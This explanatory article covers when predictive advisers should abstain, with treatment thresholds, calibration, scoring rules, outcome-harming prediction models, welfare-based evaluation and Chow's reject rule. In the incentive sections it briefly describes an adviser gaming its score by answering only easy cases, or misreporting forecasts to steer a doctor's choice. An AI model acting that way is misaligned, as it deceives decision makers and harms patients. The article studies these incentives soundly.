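# When Advisory Systems Should Abstain from Predicting, and How Abstention Affects Outcomes

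## What does it mean for an adviser to abstain?

An advisory system, or adviser, is a person or a program that gives a prediction or a recommendation to someone else, who then makes the decision. Examples include a weather service, a consulting physician, and software that estimates for a bank how likely a borrower is to default. An adviser *abstains* when it gives no prediction on a case where it could have given one.

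Most programs cannot abstain unless somebody builds in the option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the ordinary predictive model as one that returns an answer for every input, even when it is probably wrong, and traces research on models that can abstain back to 1970. It gives two reasons to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, since patients with near-identical records sometimes have different outcomes, and more records of the same kind will not help tell them apart. Or a case may be novel, unlike anything in the data the program learned from, perhaps only because a sensor broke.

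Abstention raises two questions. The first is whether people should judge an adviser by how often it is right or by what happens to the people it serves. The second is what changes when the adviser can decline to answer. The questions are connected because an adviser that chooses which cases to answer also chooses which cases count towards its record.

### From the patient to the outcome

Suppose a program estimates a patient's risk of having some illness, and a doctor decides whether to treat. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this process. Y is whether the patient is ill, which nobody observes directly. The doctor has some information about Y, H, from training, examining the patient and talking to them. The program computes a signal, A, from the records of earlier patients. The doctor combines H and A into a decision, δ(H,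 A), which affects the patient.

The model records that result as a *loss*, a number assigned to each combination of truth and decision, with higher numbers for worse results. Leaving an ill patient untreated might have a loss of 4, for example. *Welfare* is how well things turn out for the people affected, by a stated measure such as the share of patients who escape death and severe complications. How well a loss reflects welfare depends on the numbers people choose for it. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) notes that physicians and patients tend to value the same outcomes differently, and that the patients' views ultimately matter more.

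The program's estimate affects the patient only through what the doctor does with it. Even an excellent estimate changes nothing if the doctor would have made the same decision anyway, and it can harm the patient if the doctor misreads it.

### The treatment threshold

How high must the risk be before the doctor should treat? Suppose that a needless treatment costs 1 and a missed illness costs 4, in whatever unit, and that the two correct decisions cost nothing. Call the patient's risk p. Treatment does harm only if the patient is healthy, so its expected loss (the average over many such patients) is (1 − p) × 1. Leaving the patient untreated does harm only if the patient is ill, so its expected loss is p × 4. Treatment is the better choice when

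4p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/5.

The doctor should treat when the risk exceeds 20%. At exactly 20%, both choices have an expected loss of 0.8, so neither is better.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applied this kind of reasoning to medical treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic formula for the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H, which earlier stood for the doctor's information, is now the net harm of treating someone who is not. With B = 4 and H = 1, the threshold is again 20%. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so people don't have to agree on the unit.

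Accounting for real harms can lower the threshold considerably. Wynants and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They assign a harm of 5 to an unneeded operation, 95 to a missed cancer, and 15 to a cancer that is found and treated, since some treated patients also die or suffer severe complications. Finding a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

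The formula assumes that the value of each outcome stays the same whatever the probability of disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the calculation then counts the clot twice. For such cases, they set a threshold on the risk of the event itself, equal to the harm of treatment divided by the proportion by which treatment cuts that risk. The formula also assumes that the doctor can only treat or not treat. When a further test is available, Pauker and Kassirer derive two thresholds, and the doctor should test if the probability of disease falls between them.

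### Standards for a prediction

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct, so 86 correct diagnoses in 100 patients is an accuracy of 86%. It is easy to understand, but it counts all mistakes as equally bad. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) treats plain right-or-wrong scoring as the special case of a 50% decision threshold. A patient whose risk is 25% is probably healthy, but treating them is still the right decision at the costs above.

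The published ADNEX results show the same split across a whole group of patients, 41% of whom had a malignant tumour. The model made the fewest mistakes at a cut-off of 31%, where it flagged 88% of the cancers and correctly cleared 85% of the benign tumours. At a cut-off of 20%, it flagged 93% and cleared 80%. For every 1,000 such patients, that is roughly 138 mistakes at 31% and 147 at 20%. But if each missed cancer counts as 4 and each needless intervention as 1, the total loss is about 285 at 31% and 233 at 20%, so by that measure the less accurate rule is better for the patients.

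*Calibration* applies to probabilities, not yes-or-no answers. In an example from Wynants and colleagues, about 30 of every 100 women with a predicted cancer risk of 30% should have a malignancy. The treatment threshold depends on calibration, because a doctor who treats patients above 20% will treat the wrong people if the program's 20% really means 10%. Calibration is not enough by itself. A program that gave every patient the clinic's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a doctor choose whom to treat.

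A *proper scoring rule* scores probability forecasts so that honest reporting gives the best expected score, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome. The standard example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that the risk is 20% expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 20%, 0.17 from reporting 10%, and 0.25 from reporting 50%. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), who review the Brier score in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so whoever picks the rule has to consider what the forecasts are for.

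Two more measures apply when an adviser may abstain. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which it gives a prediction. The second measure is the average loss on the answered cases, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) pairs with coverage. If a program answers for 80 patients out of 100 and is wrong about 4 of them, its coverage is 80% and its error rate on answered cases is 5%. Neither number measures what happened to the other 20 patients. *Selective prediction* means showing only the predictions judged reliable and withholding the rest, which usually lowers the error rate but also reduces coverage.

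The *value of information* is how much a piece of information is expected to improve the doctor's decision. Suppose half of 100 patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 50%, but the doctor knows only that the average is 30%. Because 30% is above the threshold, the doctor treats everyone, and the 70 needless treatments produce a total loss of 70. If the program shows which patients are in which half, the doctor treats only the high-risk half. The loss is then 45, with 25 from needless treatments and 20 from five missed illnesses, so the value of the information is 25.

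Amin and colleagues define this value on the assumption that the decision maker uses the information as well as possible. The value is therefore never negative, because an ideal user can ignore information that doesn't help, and it is the most a real doctor can gain. They also separate the value of a signal alone from its value on top of what the doctor already knows. If the doctor could have told the two halves apart by examining the patients, the program would have added nothing, however accurate it was. A signal can also be worth more on top of the doctor's knowledge than alone. With a rare disease, for example, the doctor's evidence and the program's may justify treatment only when combined.

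Meteorologists faced this problem of rival standards early. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster believes), quality (it matches what happened) and value (it benefits the people who use it). Proper scoring rules are meant to secure consistency. Accuracy and calibration are measures of quality, and the value of information belongs with value.

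### Silence and things that resemble it

In an *announced abstention*, the decision maker learns that the adviser has withheld a prediction. The doctor opens the record and finds a notice that the program gives no estimate for this patient. The notice suggests that the case is hard or unusual, and how clinicians respond to it is an empirical question.

Unannounced silence gives the doctor no such information, because the doctor cannot tell it apart from having no adviser. But if a program sounds an alarm only for high-risk patients, and the doctor knows that it has checked this one, the absence of an alarm amounts to a forecast of low risk. If the program was in fact unable to assess the patient, the doctor will infer a forecast that the program did not make.

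*Deferral* is an abstention that passes the decision to a named fallback, usually a human. Balsubramani's *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (2016) gives the example of a general practitioner facing ambiguous symptoms, who can commit to a diagnosis that may be wrong or refer the patient to a specialist, which is safer but takes extra time and money. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) presents deferral as a generalization of the older reject option. Reject-option models penalize each rejected case, whereas a deferring system sends the case to an expert, who can also be wrong.

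Papers use "deferral" and "abstention" in different ways. In *GLiDE* (2026), "deferral" means that the surrounding software discards the model's answers when they fall below a confidence cut-off. "Explicit abstention" means that the model has learned "I don't know" as one of the answers it can choose. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention" for any refusal by a large language model to answer, and its framework covers human values as well as the limits of the model's knowledge.

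A vague answer is still a prediction, not an abstention. If a program forecasts with 90% probability that a patient will stay in hospital for between three and nine days, a two-week stay would be evidence against the forecast. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) covers how to score such ranges. A set of possible diagnoses is also a prediction, because it rules out every diagnosis outside the set. A vague answer may still fail to settle the decision. If the threshold for treatment is a 20% risk, an estimate of "10% to 30%" gives the doctor some information, but not enough to decide whether to treat.

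A forecast of 50% is not an abstention either. To the doctor with a 20% threshold, it is a clear signal to treat. Under the Brier score it earns a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, whereas an abstention has no score until someone decides what penalty it should carry. But human advisers often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, find suspiciously many answers of 50 in surveys that ask for probabilities, and attribute them to this use of the phrase rather than to a belief in even odds. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2011), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, suspected that the habit was strongest among people with little education or little ease with numbers, and examined whether asking for a "don't know" explanation would help. A listener who hears "50%" from a person may therefore have to ask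 whether it means even odds or "I don't know".

### What happens instead

When the adviser abstains, the doctor still has to decide what to do for the patient. Every abstention therefore has a *fallback*: the human decides alone, a default rule applies, or everyone waits for more information. The effect of abstaining depends on which fallback is used.

Go back to the 100 patients and pick one whose risk the program would have put at 10%. Had the doctor seen that number, the patient would have gone untreated, at an expected loss of 0.4. Now let the program withhold it:

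| Fallback | What the patient gets | Expected loss | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor decides alone, knowing only the 30% average | Treatment | 0.9 | 0.5 worse |
| A default rule: no treatment without a score above 20% | No treatment | 0.4 | None |
| Delay: a reliable test that costs 0.2 | Whatever the test supports | 0.2 | 0.2 better |

The program, the patient and the abstention are the same in all three rows. The last row somewhat overstates the benefit of abstaining. A doctor who had seen the 10% estimate could have ordered the same test, so the gain comes from a clinic rule that reserves the test for cases where the program abstains.

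Researchers who design advice for human decision makers build in this comparison from the start. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, describe a person's response to an algorithm partly by what the person would decide if the algorithm sent no recommendation. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying AI agents in companies, treats human review as part of the system and measures the reliability of the human and the program together. Both approaches need data beyond a log of the program's predictions. To fill in even one row of the table, a hospital would have to record what its doctors did with the patients for whom the program gave no estimate, and how those patients fared.

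## Should an adviser be judged by its accuracy or by the outcomes it produces?

A prediction model that guides treatment changes what happens to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) proves that such a model can make patients worse off while its predictions still appear accurate. Hospitals generally adopt a model because it predicted well in a validation study, but van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues argue in the paper that this is the wrong test.

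### A good predictor that harms patients

One example concerns palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving less of it. A medical centre decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest, assuming that the side effects are worth bearing for them. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients it could have helped and giving it to patients who gain nothing from it.

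In an invented example, 50 of 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other 50 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with radiotherapy but only 20% without. When the centre treated everyone, 50 patients survived, 30 with slow-growing tumours and 20 with fast-growing ones. Once it follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, only 10 of them survive, and the total falls to 40.

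*Discrimination* is a model's ability to give higher probabilities to the patients who turn out to have the outcome. The usual measure is the AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For two groups of patients, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing tumours, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) derive in the preprint of the same paper. While the centre treated everyone, both shares were 30 out of 50, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards they were 30 out of 40 and 40 out of 60, and the AUC was 0.71. If we treat the model as predicting survival for slow-growing tumours and death for fast-growing ones, its accuracy also rose, from 60%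 to 70%. Both scores rose because the ten additional deaths were all among patients with fast-growing tumours, whom the model had already ranked lower.

The theorem covers a deliberately simple setting. The treatment, the outcome and the patient feature in the model each take only two values. Before the model arrived, the clinic treated everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats patients whose predicted probability lies above a threshold, and this rule must treat one group and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, some models harm patients and still have an AUC at least as high as before, which is what van Amsterdam and colleagues mean by "self-fulfilling". (The individual forecasts need not come true. In the example, the model's 40% for fast-growing tumours turned into 20%.)

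The paper also shows that if treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome in either group, and no outcome is certain, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. The model does harm exactly when the new rule withdraws treatment from a group it was helping or starts treatment in a group it hurts. Neither condition depends on how well the model predicted in the old data, so a good validation study guarantees nothing about the effect on patients.

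Whether a rising AUC is good news therefore depends on what the clinic did before:

| Whom the clinic treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
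| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row fits a clinic that starts giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients whom the model rates at high risk of a heart attack. If the drugs work, these patients have fewer heart attacks, their outcomes become harder to distinguish from those of low-risk patients, and the model's AUC drops. If the clinic withdrew the model because of that drop, it would lose a tool that was helping patients.

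In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found cases in which using a prediction model harmed patients, sometimes while its AUC rose by more than 0.1. This shows that such harm is possible and that the AUC cannot rule it out, but the simulations used no patient data and do not establish how often it occurs. The closest real case they name is the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis, and they do not show that it has harmed anyone.

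Calibration, by contrast, would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But a model that doubled survival would also appear miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old data and still calibrated after deployment, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes a little too far because it considers only the predicted outcome. A centre that stopped irradiating the *slow*-growing tumours would spare 50 patients the side effects without changing survival or calibration.

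### Accuracy as a choice about whom to serve

A more general argument for outcomes comes from welfare economics. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write social welfare as the population average of w × u, where u is how much a person benefits under a policy and w is the weight a planner gives that person. Accuracy is the special case in which each person's benefit is 1 if the prediction about them is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and everyone has the same weight. So developers who maximize accuracy are making a welfare judgement, perhaps without noticing, that a correct prediction is worth as much to someone who would have been fine anyway as to someone whose life depends on it.

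Their main example is a school with money to help some students pass an exam they need to graduate. The school trains a model to predict which students the help will work for, and admits them. Even if the model is accurate, some of the chosen students may not turn up, and applicants may learn to look more promising than they are. The model also doesn't account for who gets the help or how much passing matters to each student.

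An obvious fix is to weight each prediction by its value to the person concerned. But only that person knows the value, and they have a reason to exaggerate it, because a higher stated value makes training favor accuracy for them. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) proposes running an auction before training, so that overstating the value costs money, and then training the classifier to maximize total value. People pay only at the training stage, and later users benefit for free. An auction seems better suited to businesses than to patients, whose bids would partly reflect their wealth.

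### What a better prediction is worth

Once outcomes are the standard, prediction has to compete with other uses of the same money. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, considers a planner who can give something useful, such as tutoring, to at most a share α of the population, and gives it to the people whom a model expects to gain most. He defines the *prediction–access ratio* as the welfare gained from slightly wider access divided by the welfare gained from slightly better prediction. If the gains follow a linear regression model with a normal distribution, the ratio is

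γ/α,

where γ is the square root of the share of the variation in gains that the model explains. Take a model that explains 1% of the variation, so that γ = 0.1, and a programme that reaches 1% of people. The ratio is 10. The planner should hire more tutors, unless widening access costs more than ten times as much as improving the model. When the gain is all or nothing, such as finding a job, Perdomo's formula gives about 100 for the same figures.

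This result is strong but applies only when the planner knows the costs, can estimate the effects directly, and is handing out something that benefits most recipients, which is a narrow class of problems. Perdomo excludes invasive medical examinations, for example, where much of the value of prediction comes from sparing people the examination would hurt. The result also doesn't cover the treatment with the 20% threshold, because that treatment harms healthy people.

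A perfect prediction can still leave people unsure what to do. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2024) give the example of a college that wants its first-year students to return for a second year. Suppose students return only if they have both enough free time and enough calculus, and each student has a 1/4 chance of lacking time and an independent 1/4 chance of lacking calculus. Of 16 typical students, nine return, three lack only time, three lack only calculus, and one lacks both.

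A perfect forecast of who will return identifies the seven students who will leave, but not their reasons for leaving. If the college tutors all seven in calculus, it keeps three of them. Tutoring a student costs 0.3 of the value of keeping one, so the net gain is 3 − 2.1 = 0.9. If the college instead uses a test that identifies students who have time but lack calculus, it tutors three students, keeps all three, and gains 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. The test is worth more than twice as much as the perfect forecast, even though it is a poor predictor of who will return and is wrong about four students in 16. Liu and colleagues prove that, for models built from yes-or-no factors like these, predicting the outcome is the best guide to action only where a single action is decisive.

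### The less accurate teammate

Both of those arguments concern a planner who acts directly on the prediction. With an adviser, a person stands in between, and Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, ask which program serves that person best. In their model, the person sees the program's answer and its confidence, and either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs β, and solving the case costs λ in time and effort. If the person is right with probability a when working alone, accepting is the better choice when the program's confidence is at least

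a − λ/(1 + β).

With a perfect human (a = 1), β = 1 and λ = 0.5, that threshold is 75%. For example, two calibrated programs might each face 100 cases. Program A is 90% confident on 60 cases and 70% confident on the other 40, so it is right about 82 times. The person accepts the first 60 answers, which scores 54 − 6 = 48, and solves the other 40 for 0.5 each, which adds 20 for a total of 68. Program B is 90% confident on 70 cases and guesses on the other 30, so it is right about 78 times. The person accepts the first 70 answers, which scores 63 − 7 = 56, and solves the other 30, which adds 15 for a total of 71. The team does better with Program B, even though it is less accurate, because Program A's extra accuracy is in cases the person redoes anyway.

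Bansal and colleagues then trained programs to maximize the team's expected payoff. On an artificial dataset built to resemble their illustration, accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the average payoff earned rose from 0.593 to 0.654. They also trained two kinds of model on each of four real datasets, covering lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths. The *expected* payoff, calculated from the program's own stated confidence, usually rose, but the payoff *earned* on the true answers fell in all eight cases. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the quantity they trained on and the one they measured, a known problem in machine learning. The experiments also involved no people, and used a formula in place of the human. The paper makes a sound argument that the most accurate program need not be the best teammate, but offers little evidence that anyone can train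 a better one in this way.

Later research, including the models of McLaughlin and Spiess and of Amin and colleagues, kept the aim and relaxed this picture of the user.

### The case for accuracy

A large practical advantage of accuracy is that people can measure it. A tumour is malignant or benign whatever a program predicts, so a hospital that sends every removed tumour to a pathologist can score the program on those cases from its own records. A tumour that nobody removes may never get a pathologist's diagnosis, so these records have gaps. The radiotherapy problem does not arise in the same way for a diagnosis of what is already there as it does for a forecast of what will happen to a patient, because treatment can change the outcome being forecast.

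Measuring outcomes is slow and expensive by comparison. Suppose a hospital wants to test whether a program changes survival, with the conventional 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To detect a drop in survival from 50% to 40%, it would need about 400 patients with the program and 400 without. To detect a drop from 50% to 48%, it would need nearly 10,000 in each group. Most useful advice probably has effects closer to the second size, so a developer who had to wait for a trial that large before each revision could rarely update the program.

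Judging an adviser by its accuracy also avoids arguments about values. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that critics find welfare measures subjective, and that these measures require comparing one person's benefit with another's and presuppose a central planner who sets the weights. A calibrated probability requires none of these judgments. If one doctor treats patients when the probability is above 20% and another when it is above 6%, both can use the same estimate, whereas a program tuned to recommend treatment at 20% would serve only the first. This is a sensible division of labour, in which the adviser is responsible for the facts and the decision maker for the values. Rosenfeld and Xu consider this objection under the name "divide and conquer", and reply that research on fairness in machine learning arose because social concerns had to be included in the training objective itself. That may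 be right for a program that assigns school places, but it is less convincing for one that gives a doctor a probability.

An accuracy measure can also take the stakes into account. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) describes how to turn any decision problem into a proper scoring rule, by scoring each forecast on the result of the action that would be best if the forecast were right. For the doctor with the 20% threshold, the rule would give a penalty of 1 for a forecast above 20% if the patient was healthy, and a penalty of 4 for a forecast below 20% if the patient was ill. The hospital still has to choose these penalties, but it can then score the program on old records without needing to know what any doctor did.

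Finally, an adviser rewarded for accuracy has no incentive to influence which treatment the doctor picks, as long as the treatment doesn't affect what it predicts. Rewarding an adviser for outcomes gives it a reason to influence that choice. If its view of a good outcome differs from the patient's, it may then steer the doctor toward goals the patient doesn't share, even though nobody gave it a say in the decision.

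### What each standard rewards

Suppose a patient has a 25% risk, which makes treatment the right choice at the earlier costs of 1 and 4. The adviser knows the risk and wants to be paid as much as possible.

| What the adviser's pay depends on | Its best report |
|---|---|
| The share of yes-or-no answers that are correct | "Healthy" |
| The Brier score | 25% |
| A share of the patient's outcome, with a doctor who treats above 20% | Any figure above 20% |
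| A share of the patient's outcome, with a doctor who treats only above 50% | Any figure above 50% |

Paying the adviser for correct answers rewards the wrong advice here. If the adviser can also abstain without penalty, it has a reason to answer only easy cases. Paying it by the Brier score rewards it for reporting the probability it believes. Paying it a share of the outcome gets the patient treated but doesn't reward precision, because 25% and 95% lead to the same treatment and the same pay. With the over-cautious doctor in the last row, a share of the outcome rewards exaggeration. The exaggeration helps the patient (an expected loss of 0.75 with treatment against 1 without) until the doctor notices the inflated numbers and starts to discount them.

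Rewarding advisers for outcomes is still a serious proposal, because accuracy scoring can reward dishonesty when an adviser forecasts the result of each available action. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that a standard proper scoring rule does not ensure honesty in this case, because only one action is taken. An adviser who would score better if the doctor chose surgery, perhaps because its result is easier to predict, can say the drug won't work. The doctor then operates, and the false forecast about the drug is never tested. Accuracy scoring can therefore give an adviser a stake in the decision when the advice is about what to do, though not when it is a diagnosis.

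One remedy, set out in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), is for the decision maker to choose partly at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide the adviser's score by the probability of the action taken. If the doctor prescribes the drug with probability 1%, the forecast for the drug is scored only 1% of the time, but its score is then multiplied by 100. On average these two effects cancel, so the adviser gains nothing by pushing the doctor either way. But the doctor must sometimes choose the treatment that looks worse, and Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that doing so less often makes the payments vary more. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has advisers compete in a zero-sum contest, where steering the decision brings no benefit, although forecasts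 for the actions not taken can still be inaccurate.

The decision maker doesn't have to randomize if it pays the adviser a fraction of its own reward. Wang and Pfeiffer report that earlier work showed this gives a single adviser the same interests as the decision maker, who can then simply follow the advice. They add that nobody knows how to extend the scheme to several advisers who disagree. They propose paying one adviser this way to obtain its private evidence, then scoring all the others on how well they forecast that evidence. The others' pay doesn't depend on the decision, so they have no reason to steer it, but this method fails if the advisers collude.

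An adviser may also have a stake in the decision, like a surgeon who earns more by operating. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules for this situation, with payments set so that the expert still does best by reporting honestly.

A further weakness of all the outcome-based schemes is that they pay the adviser a fraction of the patient's outcome rather than a fraction of the improvement due to the advice. An adviser in a clinic full of healthy people would be paid well even if it contributed nothing. To pay for the improvement, the clinic would have to know what would have happened without the advice.

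### The outcome of the action not taken

A bank's records show how hard it is to find out what outcomes an adviser produces. Suppose that a repaid loan gains the bank one unit, a default loses it one unit, and a refusal changes nothing. A program recommends whether to lend, and a loan officer decides. Of 15 applications, the program and the officer agree to refuse five and grant five, and four of the five loans are repaid. For the other five, the program recommends lending but the officer refuses.

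The records are the same whether the officer was right or wrong about those five. If the program knew more, perhaps four of them would have repaid, and following the program would have gained the bank 3. If the officer knew more, perhaps only two would have repaid, and following the program would have lost the bank 1. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026), from which this example is adapted, uses it to prove that when both parties do what they think best, no amount of such data can reveal which of them is better informed.

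Most of Babichenko's paper is about a decision maker and an adviser who each care only about being named the winner. In each round, both pick one of several actions. One of them knows everything the other knows, plus something that improves decisions. An observer sees the recommendation, the decision and the decision's result, but never the result of a rejected recommendation. The observer scores each round, averages the scores and names a winner. Babichenko calls this a *scoring test*.

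| Order of choices | Can a scoring test identify the better-informed party? |
|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | Yes, with any number of actions, even if the problem changes every round |
| One sees the other's choice first | Not in general, even if the same problem repeats forever |
| The adviser goes first, and one of two actions has a known, fixed result | Yes |
| The decision maker goes first, and one of two actions has a known, fixed result | No |

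In the test for simultaneous choices with two actions, the decision maker gains the value of the result if the recommendation matched the decision and loses that value if it didn't. The decision maker therefore tries to match the adviser, while the adviser tries to avoid a match. The amount at stake depends on the action taken, so playing well requires knowing how good the actions are, and the better-informed party wins in the long run. However, the game leads to worse outcomes for everyone else. If both parties know that one action is worth 9 and the other 1, the decision maker's best strategy is to choose the better action only one time in ten, because a mismatch on that action loses 9 instead of 1.

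Babichenko proves that this defect is unavoidable. With two actions and simultaneous choices, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the welfare the decision maker could have achieved, and tossing a coin already guarantees half.

The positive result in the third row matters most for advisory systems, since the program usually makes its recommendation first. It applies to the bank, where the result of a refusal is known. The test ignores refusals and, for each loan granted, checks whether the program's recommendation turned out to be a mistake. A better-informed officer can win, but to do so she has to grant recommended loans that she expects to fail, so that everyone can see them fail. She also refuses loans that the program is right to recommend, so that the test doesn't count its correct recommendations.

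More elaborate tests can do better when choices are simultaneous. An observer could run the peculiar game only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in all the other rounds. This test identifies the better-informed party with a probability as close to 1 as the observer likes, and it loses no welfare in the long run because the rounds used for the peculiar game become ever rarer. When the decision maker goes first, though, Babichenko proves that no test can both identify the better-informed party and encourage the best decisions if the parties' game under that test has an equilibrium. He leaves open what general tests could achieve otherwise.

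Advice can still be evaluated in part, because the impossibility results depend on the two parties communicating only through their choices. If both must also forecast the result of the action actually taken, the observer can compare their squared errors, and the better-informed party will have the smaller error. Accuracy on the actions taken can therefore show which of two advisers knows more, which a record of decisions and results cannot. But it doesn't show whether the bank would have been better off taking the advice.

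### Randomizing who sees the prediction

Unlike Babichenko's observer, who can only watch, a hospital can intervene. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a random selection of caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' average outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers have no access. They call this design, a cluster randomized trial, the best available test of whether a model is safe to deploy. Comparing patients before and after the model's arrival is a weaker test, because other things at the hospital may have changed in the meantime. In the invented radiotherapy example, a trial would show 40% survival with the model and 50% without, so no one would mistake the rising AUC for a benefit to patients.

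Such a trial measures the effect of the whole system, so its result depends on the model, how doctors react to it and what doctors do without it. A hospital needs to know this effect before buying the program. The result is less useful for deciding when the program should abstain, because a model that helps with most patients but misleads doctors about a few can still improve outcomes on average.

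A variation on the design would answer that question. The program computes and stores a prediction for every patient, and a random draw determines whether the doctor sees it. Among patients with similar predictions, or similar levels of confidence, researchers can then compare those whose doctors saw the prediction with those whose doctors did not. Where the first group does worse, the program should abstain. Adding a third group, whose doctors see a notice that the program has withheld its prediction, would separate the effect of losing the prediction from the effect of the notice. If patients are randomized individually, doctors may learn from the predictions they see and treat later patients differently even without one. Randomizing whole wards or clinics would reduce this problem, but it requires more patients.

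Randomly withholding predictions also lets a hospital measure their accuracy. If a patient's doctors never saw the prediction, it could not have influenced the treatment, so the hospital can compare it with what happened to measure discrimination and calibration under ordinary care. The hospital can't make this comparison after a full rollout, because doctors then see the predictions for all patients.

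A trial still measures averages, so it cannot show whether the advice was right for a particular patient. Its results apply to the doctors who took part and the version of the program they used. In laboratory versions with paid volunteers, the results also depend on how the volunteers are paid. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments* warns that if researchers pay people under one scoring rule and evaluate them under another, the same choice can be good under the first rule and bad under the second. For example, volunteers might earn a bonus for each correct diagnosis, while the researchers count a missed illness as equal to four needless treatments. A volunteer who leaves a patient with a 25% risk untreated has then done what the bonus rewards, and looks like a poor decision maker only because the researchers used a different rule.

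A trial also can't determine how much weight each outcome should get. Suppose it finds that showing the predictions prevents three missed cancers per 1,000 patients and causes 20 more needless operations. With the ADNEX harms of 80 for a missed cancer (compared with finding and treating it) and 5 for a needless operation, the predictions prevent 240 units of harm and cause 100. With the simpler ratio of 4 to 1, they prevent 12 units and cause 20, so the same trial result favors withholding the predictions.

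## When should the system hand a case over instead of predicting?

In the simplest setting, people respond to advice predictably and abstaining has no side effects. For example, a doctor learns nothing about the patient from an abstention and works just as carefully as before. The system can then decide whether to abstain by comparing only the expected loss if it predicts with the expected loss if it doesn't.

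### Chow's rule

The classic version of this comparison comes from machines that read printed characters. When poor printing or noise in the device made a character hard to recognize, the machine could reject it rather than guess. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a statistical decision. The designer assigns a loss to each kind of error, to a rejection and to a correct reading, and the machine picks the response with the lowest expected loss. Chow (1970) later analysed how errors and rejections trade off under the best possible rule.

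Suppose that a correct prediction costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs d. If the system's best prediction has a probability e of being wrong, predicting costs e on average, while abstaining costs d whatever the truth is. The system should therefore abstain when

e > d.

When e = d, predicting and handing the case over lead to the same loss. The choice on one case doesn't affect the loss on any other, so following the rule for each case also minimizes the total loss.

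With d = 0.2, a diagnostic program should answer "ill" when the probability of illness is above 80%, answer "healthy" when it is below 20%, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program can follow this rule without knowing the exact probability. For example, it should answer "ill" whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

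With two possible answers, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so a system should never abstain when d is more than 0.5. With 16 possible answers, the best guess can be wrong up to 15 times in 16, so abstaining can be worthwhile even when d is well above 0.5.

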